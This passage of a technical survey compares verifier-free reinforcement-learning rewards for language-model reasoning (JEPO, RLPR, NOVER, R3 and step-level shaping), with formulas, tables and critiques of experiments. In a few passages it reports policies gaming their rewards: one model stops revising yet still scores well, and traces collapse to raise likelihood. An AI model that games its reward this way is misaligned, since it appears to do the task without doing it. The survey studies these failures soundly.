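The simplest way to protect against copied answers is to have the policy write its traces from the question alone. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) presents LaTRO, which treats reasoning as sampling from a latent distribution and has the model evaluate its own traces, without external feedback or a separate reward model. On mathematics and science problems, LaTRO outperformed the baseline models and supervised fine-tuning across several model architectures. The paper concludes that pretrained models already have reasoning abilities that such training can bring out.

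JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, also draws its traces from the policy. The gradient of Jensen's bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)\Big]$$

As in VeriFree, one term trains the trace and the other trains the answer, but here the trace's reward is a log-probability and the answer term has a fixed weight of 1.

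JEPO's main version uses the tighter bound with several traces. The advantage of trace $i$ is the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability over all $n$ traces, minus the logarithm of its average over the other $n-1$. If two traces are sampled and give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their advantages are 3.82 and −0.68. Under the single-trace bound, they would be 4.50 and −4.50. The tighter bound penalizes a failed trace much less when another trace succeeded, which gives the policy more freedom to try different approaches.

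On MATH, with four traces per question, this version reached about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with a symbolic answer checker and did better than the single-trace version. In runs with one, two, four and eight traces, more traces gave higher training accuracy for the same drift from the starting model.

### JEPO on proofs

A checker can already grade short mathematical answers, so they don't show what JEPO adds. To test it where no checker works, Tang and colleagues extracted 58,088 proofs from NuminaMath, most of them several sentences or paragraphs long and with no short final answer. After removing headings and labels, they held out a tenth for testing and trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each problem, the policy wrote four traces, and JEPO scored the textbook proof after each one. They mainly compared JEPO with supervised fine-tuning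 on the same proofs.

They measured success by the negative log-likelihood of the held-out proofs, which they estimated from the logarithm of the average probability over four traces. (The printed formula has a second logarithm inside the average, apparently by mistake.) They did not grade proofs written by the models, because they considered long proofs too hard for even frontier models to assess.

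In every run, the negative log-likelihood first dropped sharply, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the models learning the format. After that, at both model sizes, models trained with JEPO predicted the held-out proofs better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. JEPO was ahead after the same number of passes through the data, and its curve levelled off at a lower value. The paper plots these results but does not state the size of the difference. JEPO also uses more computation per pass, since it generates four traces for every proof and supervised fine-tuning generates none.

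A second experiment, with the 70-billion-parameter model, varied the weight of the answer term. The model improved much more slowly at a weight of 0.01 than at a weight of 1. With only the trace reward and no answer term, the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. On MATH, by contrast, weights between 0 and 0.01 had worked best. Tang and colleagues suggest that a trace for a short problem contains the solution steps, from which the answer follows easily, whereas a trace for a proof tends to be an outline, and the answer term trains the further skill of turning that outline into a proof.

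This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence for better reasoning. Tang and colleagues don't describe a run that keeps the answer term but leaves the traces unrewarded. Without one, the improvement over supervised fine-tuning could come either from better traces or from practice at writing proofs after varied outlines whose quality stays the same.

Their own tests on NuminaMath problems with shorter, partly checkable answers give another reason for caution. Reinforcement learning with a checker raised accuracy on these problems but did not improve the likelihood of the reference answers. It increased the combined probability of all the answer forms that the checker accepts, without favouring the form in the data set. Since accuracy can rise without the reference becoming more likely, a better likelihood on proofs is weak evidence about how many of the model's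 own proofs would be correct.

### Training the answer after a bad trace

VeriFree objects to the fixed weight on the answer term because, in its example of the apples, it trains the policy to write "6" after reasoning that arrived at 7. Tang and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their runs on MATH. They write that a large weight encourages the model to memorise the reference answer whatever the trace contains, which leads to overfitting.

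They defend the answer term as part of the objective. The bound is on the likelihood of the data, and its gradient includes both the answer term and the trace reward, so a method that keeps only the trace reward optimises that likelihood only partially. The proof experiment supports this argument, since removing the answer term made results worse. On MATH, however, the best results came from weighting the term so low that the update no longer followed the gradient of the bound, so the defence does not apply there.

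The bound with several traces goes some way towards answering the objection. Its answer term can be rewritten as

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_i)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_j)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z_i)$$

so each trace gets a weight equal to its share of the total probability. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the good trace gets about 99% of the weight and the bad one about 1%, where the single-trace bound would give them half each. But the shares always add up to 1. If all four traces on a hard question are wrong and each gives the reference answer a probability of 0.01, the answer term still trains at full strength. VeriFree's weights would average 0.01.

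A bound on the likelihood also does not guarantee that the answer depends on the trace. Jensen's bound is exact when every trace gives the reference answer the same probability, as happens when a policy has memorised the answer and produces it regardless of the trace.

Memorised answers do not help on held-out problems, so memorisation alone cannot explain JEPO's results on proofs. The answer term may still have taught the model how textbook proofs are usually written, which would make a held-out proof more probable after almost any outline. Scoring each proof after an outline written for a different problem would show how much of the improvement depends on the reasoning.

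## Correcting the reward for scale, wording and length

A reference answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a joint probability of 0.006, a log-probability of −5.1 and an average token probability of 0.95. The scorer would almost never write this exact answer, even though it predicts nearly every token. VeriFree rewards the joint probability and JEPO works with its logarithm, while the methods below average, rank or reweight the tokens. Each choice also changes how much the reward depends on factors other than reasoning, such as the reference's wording and the length of the trace.

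### What one synonym costs

Suppose the reference uses "frequently" where the scorer assigns a higher probability to "often", and "frequently" has a probability of only 0.01. In a second case, the trace is wrong, and the five tokens that depend on the reasoning, such as the figures in the conclusion, have a probability of 0.3 each. All other tokens have a probability of 0.95 in both cases.

| 100-token answer | Joint probability | Log-probability | Perplexity | Average token probability |
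|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token at 0.95 | 0.0059 | −5.13 | 1.05 | 0.950 |
| One synonym at 0.01 | 0.00006 | −9.68 | 1.10 | 0.941 |
| Five reasoning tokens at 0.3 | 0.00002 | −10.89 | 1.12 | 0.918 |

On the logarithmic scale, the odd word lowers the reward by 4.6 and the faulty reasoning lowers it by 5.8, so the two look almost equally bad. The average probability separates them much better, falling by 0.009 for the word and 0.033 for the reasoning.

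When the reward is a log-probability, a synonym that is equally unlikely after every trace doesn't affect the advantages, because the baseline subtracts its contribution. It adds noise if its probability varies between traces for reasons unrelated to their quality. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-probability but only 0.00009 to the average token probability. When the reward is the joint probability, even a synonym that is equally unlikely after every trace divides every reward by 95. It also divides every advantage by 95, unless the algorithm rescales the advantages, as GRPO does.

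Averaging can hide changes in the few tokens that depend on the reasoning. Most tokens in a long answer are articles, prepositions, punctuation and stock phrases, which the scorer predicts well after almost any trace. In the example, the probabilities of all five reasoning tokens fall sharply after the faulty trace, but the average barely changes. If the other 95 tokens were 0.034 more probable after the faulty trace, the two traces would have the same average.

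### Averaging token probabilities

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, reward the average probability, minus the score that the same reference gets with no reasoning at all:

$$r(z) = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|} \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t}), \qquad \hat r(z) = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, r(z) - r_0)\big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the average probability when the reference directly follows the question. In their synonym example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products of these probabilities differ fivefold, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

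Subtracting $r_0$ does not by itself change how traces on the same question compare, because $r_0$ is the same for all of them and cancels. Yu and colleagues describe the subtraction as removing bias that comes from the question and the reference, but only the limits on the reward affect the comparison, here by raising negative differences to 0. With $r_0$ = 0.6, traces that score 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 get rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. Training no longer distinguishes a slightly harmful trace from a very harmful one, and if every trace does worse than no reasoning, the policy learns nothing from the question.

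The third component is a filter that drops questions on which all traces score about the same, since these are usually too easy or too hard. The threshold follows a moving average of the rewards' standard deviation, because the typical spread changes during training.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and removed one component at a time. TheoremQA, one of the two tests, asks the model to apply theorems from mathematics and science:

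| Version | TheoremQA (%) | Minerva Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtraction | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without filtering | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Sequence likelihood instead of average probability | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Averaging matters far more than the other two components. Without it, training left the model worse than it started. Likelihood can still work as a reward. VeriFree uses it and scored 47.6% and 49.0% when Yu and colleagues reproduced it on the same base model, although VeriFree leaves out references of seven tokens or more and also trains the policy on the reference answer. It is also unclear what the last row tested. The alternative is described in the text as a sequence likelihood, but the printed formula takes the $n$-th root of the product, which would already correct for length.

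Across seven tests, the full method averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based verifier and 52.0% for a method with a trained verifier model. Its lead over the rule-based verifier was larger with Llama 3.1 8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller with Gemma 2 2B (26.0% against 25.3%).

To check the reward directly, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 questions, half of them mathematical. They calculated the chance that a correct response gets a higher reward than an incorrect one. On the general questions, this was 0.61 for the rule and 0.69 for the verifier model. *Checking the Checkers* puts the figure for RLPR at about 0.90. On the mathematical questions, the rule already reached 0.95, so there was little to gain. The comparison requires at least one right and one wrong response to each question, so the test leaves out questions a policy always gets right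 or always gets wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* adds that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit. Averaging limits how much one unexpected word lowers the reward, but it helps much less when the whole answer is worded differently, as in the tenant's question.

### Ranking traces by perplexity

*NOVER* (2025) starts from the perplexity of the reference answer and adjusts it for the length of the trace:

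$$P(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\log p(a^* \mid q, z)}{|a^*|\; N(|z|)}\right), \qquad N(|z|) = \max(1,\; 1 + \log |z|)$$

The scorer $p$ is a slowly updated copy of the policy, and $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the trace. The paper introduces $N$ to reduce a length bias in perplexity, but the formula gives longer traces an advantage. With natural logarithms, $N$ is 5.6 for a trace of 100 tokens and 7.0 for one of 400. Suppose the reference's average log-probability per token is −1.0 after the short trace and −1.2 after the long one. The ordinary perplexities, 2.72 and 3.32, favour the short trace. The adjusted ones are 1.20 and 1.19, so the long trace scores better even though it predicts the reference less well.

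The reward then depends only on how the traces rank by adjusted perplexity. Among $n$ valid traces for a question, the one with the lowest gets 1, the next gets $(n-1)/n$, and so on down to $1/n$. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, the best trace gets 1 and all others get 0. According to the paper, improvements in perplexity varied so widely between examples that training on the raw values was unstable.

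Ranking makes extreme values harmless, but it also discards the size of every difference. Perplexities of 1.20 and 1.21 get the same two rewards as 1.20 and 12. If eight traces for a question are equally useless, noise decides their order and they still receive the full range of rewards. RLPR's filter would tend to remove such a question.

A separate efficiency reward favors shorter traces. Each trace's reward is the fraction of the other traces that have both higher perplexity and more tokens, so being short is not enough by itself. Both rewards apply only if the output has the required format.

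An ablation shows why the method needs more than the format and ranking rewards. With only those two, some runs produced overlong, garbled text, and others cut the reasoning down to something like the name of the academic discipline. The paper attributes these failures to a mismatch between the scorer and the changing policy, and updating the scorer helped considerably. The preference for length built into $N$ may also have contributed to the long outputs. Adding the efficiency reward, combined with the condition on format, let runs recover occasionally, and the full method remained stable for over 200,000 steps. The ablation tracked output length, so it gives little evidence of how much each part adds to accuracy.

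On average over seven data sets, including general reasoning, social understanding and translation, *NOVER* raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 28.2% to 39.4% and that of the 7B model from 31.1% to 47.3%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 30.5% and 38.9%. The order reversed on FANToM, a test about what the characters in a conversation know:

| Training | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
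| None | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| NOVER | 18.7 | 23.4 |

Some FANToM questions have a false premise, such as asking what someone thought of a film when that person missed the discussion, and the model should decline to answer them. The untrained model seldom declines, so reinforcement learning has few good attempts to reinforce. NOVER uses the reference answer only to rank traces, while a method with an answer term, such as VeriFree or JEPO, would also train the policy on the reference refusals.

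### Weighting the tokens that depend on the trace

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) deals with the easy words directly. One of its tasks is to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at one such revision and ranked them by hand. In one trace, the model worked out that a section of the paper had moved and restructured the paragraph to match. In another, it gave up. The summed log-probability of the reference tokens was higher for the second trace, mainly because the better trace had made the token "2" less likely. The probabilities of only three tokens, "gives", "existing" and a full stop, varied noticeably with the quality of the reasoning, and a list of important words drawn up in advance would not have included them.

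Their *Reasoning Reflection Reward*, or R3, finds such tokens by comparing traces. For each reference token $t$, it measures the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the token's probability across the traces sampled for the question, and gives more weight to tokens that vary more:

$$r_i = \sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|} \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\; \mathrm{clip}\big(\pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid q, z_i, a^*_{<t}),\, \lambda_{\text{low}},\, \lambda_{\text{high}}\big)$$

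The setting $\omega$, usually between 1 and 2, controls how strongly the weights favour variable tokens. Clipping raises any probability below about 0.05 to that value and lowers any above about 0.85 to that value, which removes the influence of words that are always hard or always easy to predict.

In the 100-token example, suppose the five reasoning tokens have a probability of 0.9 after a good trace and 0.3 after a bad one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\omega = 2$, each reasoning token gets 1.8 times the weight of an easy token, and the gap between the two traces grows from 0.030 to 0.048. More importantly, the 95 easy tokens now count as 0.85 after both traces, so small changes in them can't hide the gap.

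The weights vary only modestly between tokens if $\sigma_t$ is a standard deviation of probabilities, as the paper's definition implies. The standard deviation of a number between 0 and 1 can hardly exceed 0.5, so with $\omega$ = 2 no token gets more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. One caption instead describes the quantity as a log-probability, which could make the weights far more uneven.

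#### How length hides the signal

Xu and colleagues also derive how fast an ordinary average loses the signal. Suppose one token out of $n$ differs by $\delta$ between good and bad traces, and the others fluctuate independently with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The informative token changes the average by $\delta/n$, while the noise in the average is about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}$. The standardized advantage is therefore roughly

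$$\frac{\delta/n}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{n}}$$

Quadrupling the answer length $n$ halves the advantage. If the fluctuations are positively correlated, the noise stops shrinking as the answer grows, and the advantage instead falls in proportion to $1/n$.

The derivation keeps the number of informative tokens fixed as the answer gets longer. If that number instead grows in proportion to length, the signal in the average stays the same while independent noise shrinks, so length would help. Xu and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of reference tokens in their data depend on the reasoning, and often less than 1% in legal contracts. Dilution is therefore a real concern, but its severity depends on how this share changes with length.

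Xu and colleagues' simulation compared the three ways of combining tokens, using groups of 16 traces and answers of 25 to 750 tokens. R3 followed the informative tokens most closely, and the average log-probability followed them least closely. Tokens with tiny probabilities were the main cause of this difference, since their logarithms can swing between −4 and −25 when the probabilities hardly change. The simulation was built around a small set of informative tokens, so it supports the arithmetic of the explanation but does not test whether real answers behave this way.

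#### Results on long answers

The main test uses four data sets. The first two columns below give the percentage of comparisons in which a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, preferred the trained model to the untrained one. The contract column gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the finance column gives accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on every data set except finance, for which they used a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

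| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Average probability, clipped | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with all additions | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

(The paper labels the average log-probability "VeriFree", though VeriFree rewards the plain probability.) The weights help most on paragraph revision and hardly at all on finance, where answers average six tokens, so there is little to dilute. R3 also learned faster. On revision, it matched average probability's best result after 96 training steps, while average probability needed 288 to reach it. The judge saw the reference revision and had to choose the candidate that best reflected its changes,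 so the revision column partly measures resemblance to the reference.

Without further safeguards, the model sometimes stopped revising paragraphs but still earned high rewards, because R3 compares traces within a group and some of 16 empty revisions will always score above others. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues had a copy of the model write a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and reject groups of answers that failed too many of them. They also filtered out questions for which even the most variable tokens varied little. This filter scored 59.8% on revision, slightly better than the 58.6% for RLPR's filter, which averages over all tokens.

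The full method is not verifier-free, because applying the criteria involves judging the policy's answers. R3 by itself is verifier-free and accounts for a little over half of the improvement on paragraph revision. Adding the criteria to the reward as a score worked less well than using them to reject groups, and it didn't prevent the empty revisions.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses unequal weights. According to Xu and colleagues, it weights each reference token by its probability under a frozen baseline model. The paper's abstract claims strong gains on complex reasoning and high robustness to policy collapse.

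### Seven training methods on four data sets

These papers used different models, data and graders, so their rewards are hard to compare. In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a group led from Meta, published a comparison under common conditions. They trained instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on short answers from MATH and DeepScaleR, and on long answers consisting of proofs from NuminaMath and written responses to general instructions from Alpaca.

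The seven methods were supervised fine-tuning without a trace, a 0/1 reward for an exact match, the probability of the reference, its average token probability, its log-probability, its log-probability per token, and JEPO. The 0/1 reward also gave a wrong answer in the right format a tenth of the full reward. All the likelihood methods included an answer term.

For Llama on MATH, with 32 traces per question, the results were:

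| Training | Likeliest answer correct (%) | Sampled answer correct (%) | Perplexity of reference | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 | 327 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 5 |
| 0/1 reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 314 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 299 |
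| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 | 303 |

The length count includes formatting, which accounts for the five tokens listed for supervised fine-tuning. For efficiency, Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only with four traces per question. It scored 43.2% on most likely answers and 35.9% on sampled ones, against 40.6% and 31.8% for the plain log-probability. The log-probability runs varied a lot, and across all the tests the authors saw no strong difference between the two methods on most likely answers.

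#### Accuracy against calibration

All five rewards in the table give similar accuracy when the model outputs its most likely answer, but their accuracy differs when it samples. To see why, suppose that after a certain kind of trace, one answer is right 70% of the time and another is right the other 30%. A probability reward is highest on average when the policy always gives the first answer, while a log-probability reward is highest on average when the policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Both policies are right 70% of the time when they output their most likely answer. When they sample, the first is still right 70% of the time, but the second is right only 58% of the time. The second has a perplexity of 1.84, while the first has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to an answer that is correct 30% of the time.

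This matches the pattern in the table and Kwiatkowski and colleagues' explanation that models trained on log-probabilities avoid being confidently wrong. Lower sampled accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. A user who wants a single answer can take the model's most likely one, and the model's better calibration helps the user judge how far to trust it.

In the other three combinations of model and short-answer data, sampled accuracy was 11 to 13 points lower with log-probability training than with the 0/1 reward. Accuracy on the most likely answers was 1.0 and 3.9 points higher in two combinations and 0.4 points lower in the third. These leads depended on the number of traces per question. With four traces, log-probability training was ahead only for Llama on DeepScaleR and trailed by about 1.5 points elsewhere.

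#### Long answers

On proofs and written responses, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the held-out references. The table gives perplexity, with the average trace length in brackets:

| Training | Proofs, Llama | Proofs, Qwen | Alpaca, Llama | Alpaca, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
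| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| Log-probability per token | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

The log-probability methods matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly because they trained the models to stop reasoning. Llama's traces on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about five of which were formatting, so the training amounted to supervised fine-tuning with more compute. The plain probability reward preserved the traces on proofs only because it was too small to teach the model anything.

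Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that does well in every setting, and Yang and colleagues call it generally more practical than the exact probability for long references. The case against average probability is weaker than Kwiatkowski and colleagues' conclusion suggests. In their tests, average probability gave a perplexity within 0.03 of log-probability's on all the long-answer data, and it lost less sampled accuracy on short answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it beat the average log-probability on all four data sets. Perplexity is a function of log-probability, so a log-probability reward trains directly for low perplexity, whereas Xu and colleagues mostly graded what the models wrote.

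### Why the traces disappeared

On short answers, traces also shrank early in log-probability training but later recovered, whereas on long answers they stayed short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they cannot fully explain this, but they found a plausible trigger. Before training, the reference answer was more probable directly after the question than after a trace the model had written. Until the model learns to use its traces, they make the reference answer less probable, so the quickest way to raise the reward is to write less.

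They checked this by generating 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. Within a question, longer traces tended to give the reference a lower log-probability, both on MATH and on proofs. Pooling all the proof questions gave a slightly positive correlation instead, because questions differ in difficulty and typical trace length. But the training algorithm compares traces on the same question, so the negative within-question correlation is the one that affects learning. Plain probabilities showed no such correlation, because the differences among tiny probabilities are close to zero. Yu and colleagues, who averaged token probabilities, also found almost no correlation between reward and response length (−0.06 on average), but they measured it on a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

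This accounts for the early fall but not for the failure to recover. One of the authors' hypotheses is that long traces take longer to train because the reward is divided among more tokens and it is harder to tell which of them helped. That would explain a dip followed by a recovery, but not why probability rewards on short answers show no dip. If the hypothesis were right, forcing traces to stay long should also have helped, but it did not.

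Their other hypothesis is that a long answer, such as a proof, may give the model enough room to reason without a written trace, because a model does some computation internally at every token it reads or writes. A short answer such as "8/5" gives it almost no room. They suggest testing this with data sets whose answers range gradually from short to long.

Teacher forcing may also contribute. When the scorer predicts the tenth line of a textbook proof, the first nine are already in its context, and they contain much of the reasoning that a trace could have supplied. A trace can then help mainly with the opening of the proof and the choice of approach, which account for a small share of the tokens.

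### Remedies that failed

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to save the traces. The first was a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy close to the initial model. The second was a penalty for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = c \cdot \min(|z| - \ell_0,\; 0)$$

They tried minimum lengths $\ell_0$ of 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens. They set $c$ to offset roughly what the policy had gained per deleted token during the first 40 steps of the original runs. Both penalties kept the traces from collapsing but made the reference answers less probable than without the penalty.

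The third remedy was a warm start, meant to get the model used to having a trace before the answer. The researchers collected traces from the untrained Llama model, then trained it to predict the textbook proof that followed each trace, but not the trace itself. Reinforcement learning from that starting point left traces of 100 to 200 tokens, so unfamiliarity does seem to be part of the cause. But the model predicted proofs only about as well as one given supervised fine-tuning with the same computing budget, so the traces had no measurable benefit.

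*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that a reward for correct labels can shorten reasoning, as likelihood rewards can. After about 70 steps, the traces shrank sharply and the model began guessing. A reward for length produced repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and a reward for approaching a target length produced fluent filler followed by a guess. The paper concludes that a length reward should count only when the final answer is correct, which can't be determined for proofs without a checker. NOVER's efficiency reward, which counts length only if perplexity is lower, is a rough substitute, but it favours shorter traces.

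### Evidence from larger models

The closest evidence on larger models comes from experiments with different designs. In earlier runs on proofs with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, JEPO did eventually beat supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that those runs lasted about ten times as long as theirs and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. Long answers may therefore need much more training before traces become useful, and model size may matter too.

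In the 14B experiments by Xu and colleagues, training with average log-probability as the reward did not improve on the untrained model for paragraph revision or medical questions, with win rates of 49.5% and 48.0%. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than the log-probability reward on revision, at 43.1%, but slightly better on medical questions, at 49.7%.

Their outputs did not collapse. The average number of tokens in trace and answer together was:

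| Training | Paragraph revision | Medical questions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 800 | 2,700 |
| Average probability | 1,700 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| R3 with all additions | 1,900 | 1,200 | 1,900 |

Outputs grew on two of the three tasks, even when the reward was the plain average probability, which had shortened traces to about 10 tokens in the 3B models on proofs. Model size is only one possible reason for the difference. Qwen3-14B had learned to reason in writing before this training, so its traces were probably useful from the start. Xu and colleagues also left out the answer term, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing its traces, and they used a learning rate one-twentieth of that in the Meta comparison.

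## Rewards for single steps and agent turns

A whole-trace reward gives every token in the trace the same credit. If an agent makes one good search and one useless one, training pushes both in the same direction. A trainer who already has a scorer and a reference answer can assign credit more precisely with little extra work, by scoring the reference after every step instead of only at the end. Each step's reward is then the gain in the reference's likelihood over the previous step.

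### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Extra rewards along the way can backfire. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, recount how a simulated cyclist earned a reward whenever it moved towards its destination and lost nothing when it moved away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their remedy is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays for a move from $s$ to $s'$

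$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses sum to zero whenever the agent circles back to the state where it started, because the potential is the same as before. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best, and that any other form will change it in some tasks.

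The likelihood gain has this form if the state is the text so far, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is $\Phi_k = \log p(a^* \mid q, s_{\le k})$. The gains over a trace of $K$ steps sum to $\Phi_K - \Phi_0$, and $\Phi_0$ is the same for every trace on the question. Ranking complete traces by total step reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by whole-trace log-likelihood.

They may not even change the average gradient. Suppose the trainer credits step $k$ with its own gain and all later ones:

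$$\sum_{j=k}^{K} g_j = \Phi_K - \Phi_{k-1}$$

The subtracted term depends only on text written before step $k$, so it is a baseline. It can change the gradient's noise, but the average gradient is the same as with a whole-trace reward. If the trainer instead credits each step only with its own gain, the objective changes. In the earlier example about powers of 7, the remark that 100 is a multiple of 4 would then get no reward, even if the next line depended on it.

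The trainer can instead add the gains to a separate reward for a correct answer. The theorem requires every finished trace to have the same potential, usually zero, so the last step must then subtract $\Phi_K$. None of the agent methods below does this, so they reward the final likelihood as well as the answer. They may therefore prefer a rollout (one complete attempt by an agent) with a worse answer if its evidence makes the reference answer more probable.

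### Clipping, normalizing and moving scorers

Clipping negative gains at zero lets a trace earn extra credit by lowering the reference answer's likelihood and then raising it again, much like the cyclist riding in circles. In natural logarithms, the second trace below has gains of +1.10, −1.10 and +1.10, which sum to 1.10 without clipping and 2.20 with it.

| Probability of the reference answer | Sum of gains | Sum with negative gains clipped |
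|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Wavering pays twice as much as reaching 0.6 and staying there. It even pays more than going straight to 0.9.

Normalizing the gains can also change how rollouts rank. Suppose one rollout raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.2 to 0.6 in a single turn, for a gain of 1.10, and another raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 in three turns, for a gain of 0.50 each. The mean of the four gains is 0.65. When the trainer subtracts this mean from each gain, the first rollout totals 0.45 and the second −0.45, although the second made the reference answer more probable. Subtracting a positive mean from every turn's gain lowers the totals of longer rollouts more, and subtracting a negative mean raises them more.

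In most of these methods the scorer is the policy, which changes with every update. The intermediate scores still cancel if the same copy of the weights scores every prefix of a trace. But if an update falls between two measurements, the same prefix gets two different scores, and the difference stays in the total. Even when the intermediate scores cancel, each update changes the potential, so the best trace may change too. Using a frozen scorer avoids both problems.

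### Rewarding written reasoning with a model chain

Early steps in written reasoning may barely raise the probability of the answer, even when they are sound. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a trace with a second chain of reasoning as well as with the answer. To produce this second chain, the policy reads the reference answer to each question and writes several chains of reasoning that lead to it. The trainer discards any in the wrong format and keeps the one that makes the reference answer most probable.

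No part of this procedure checks the reasoning in what Zhong and colleagues call a "gold" chain. The policy was given the answer when it generated the chain, and the filter favours chains that make the answer easy to predict. A chain that contains faulty reasoning and then states the reference answer could pass, as in the earlier experiments with hinted proposals.

The policy also writes ordinary traces from the question alone, and the trainer cuts each into steps of equal length. The reward for step $i$ depends on how much the trace so far, $z_{\le i}$, raises the probability of the remainder of the model chain:

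$$r_i = \max_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(c_{\ge t} \mid q, z_{\le i}) - \log \pi_\theta(c_{\ge t} \mid q, \tilde z_{\le i})\Big]$$

Here $c_{\ge t}$ is the model chain from position $t$ to its end, and $\tilde z_{\le i}$ is a masked copy of the trace so far. Taking the maximum over $t$ lets a trace match the chain even if it is ahead or behind. The subtraction removes credit for stock phrases that would have been probable anyway. The reward for the last step is instead the log-probability of the reference answer.

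Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two traces that ended in wrong answers. One began by examining the wrong dates and got 0.12 for that step. The other began by identifying the right entities and got 0.87. A reward for correct answers would have given both traces zero.

The method scores each step but averages the scores into one reward for the whole trace, so steps don't get individual credit. The trainer uses this reward only when every trace in the group fails. If any trace succeeds, it uses the outcome reward for the whole group instead. The full method therefore needs a verifier to check the produced answers and determine which reward applies.

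The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B on DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a passage, and on open-ended medical exam questions. Accuracy is the average of three model judges:

| Training | DROP (%) | Medical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 21.8 |
| VeriFree | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| Direct Reasoning Optimization | 66.7 | 20.9 |
| RLPR | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer | 68.4 | 22.4 |
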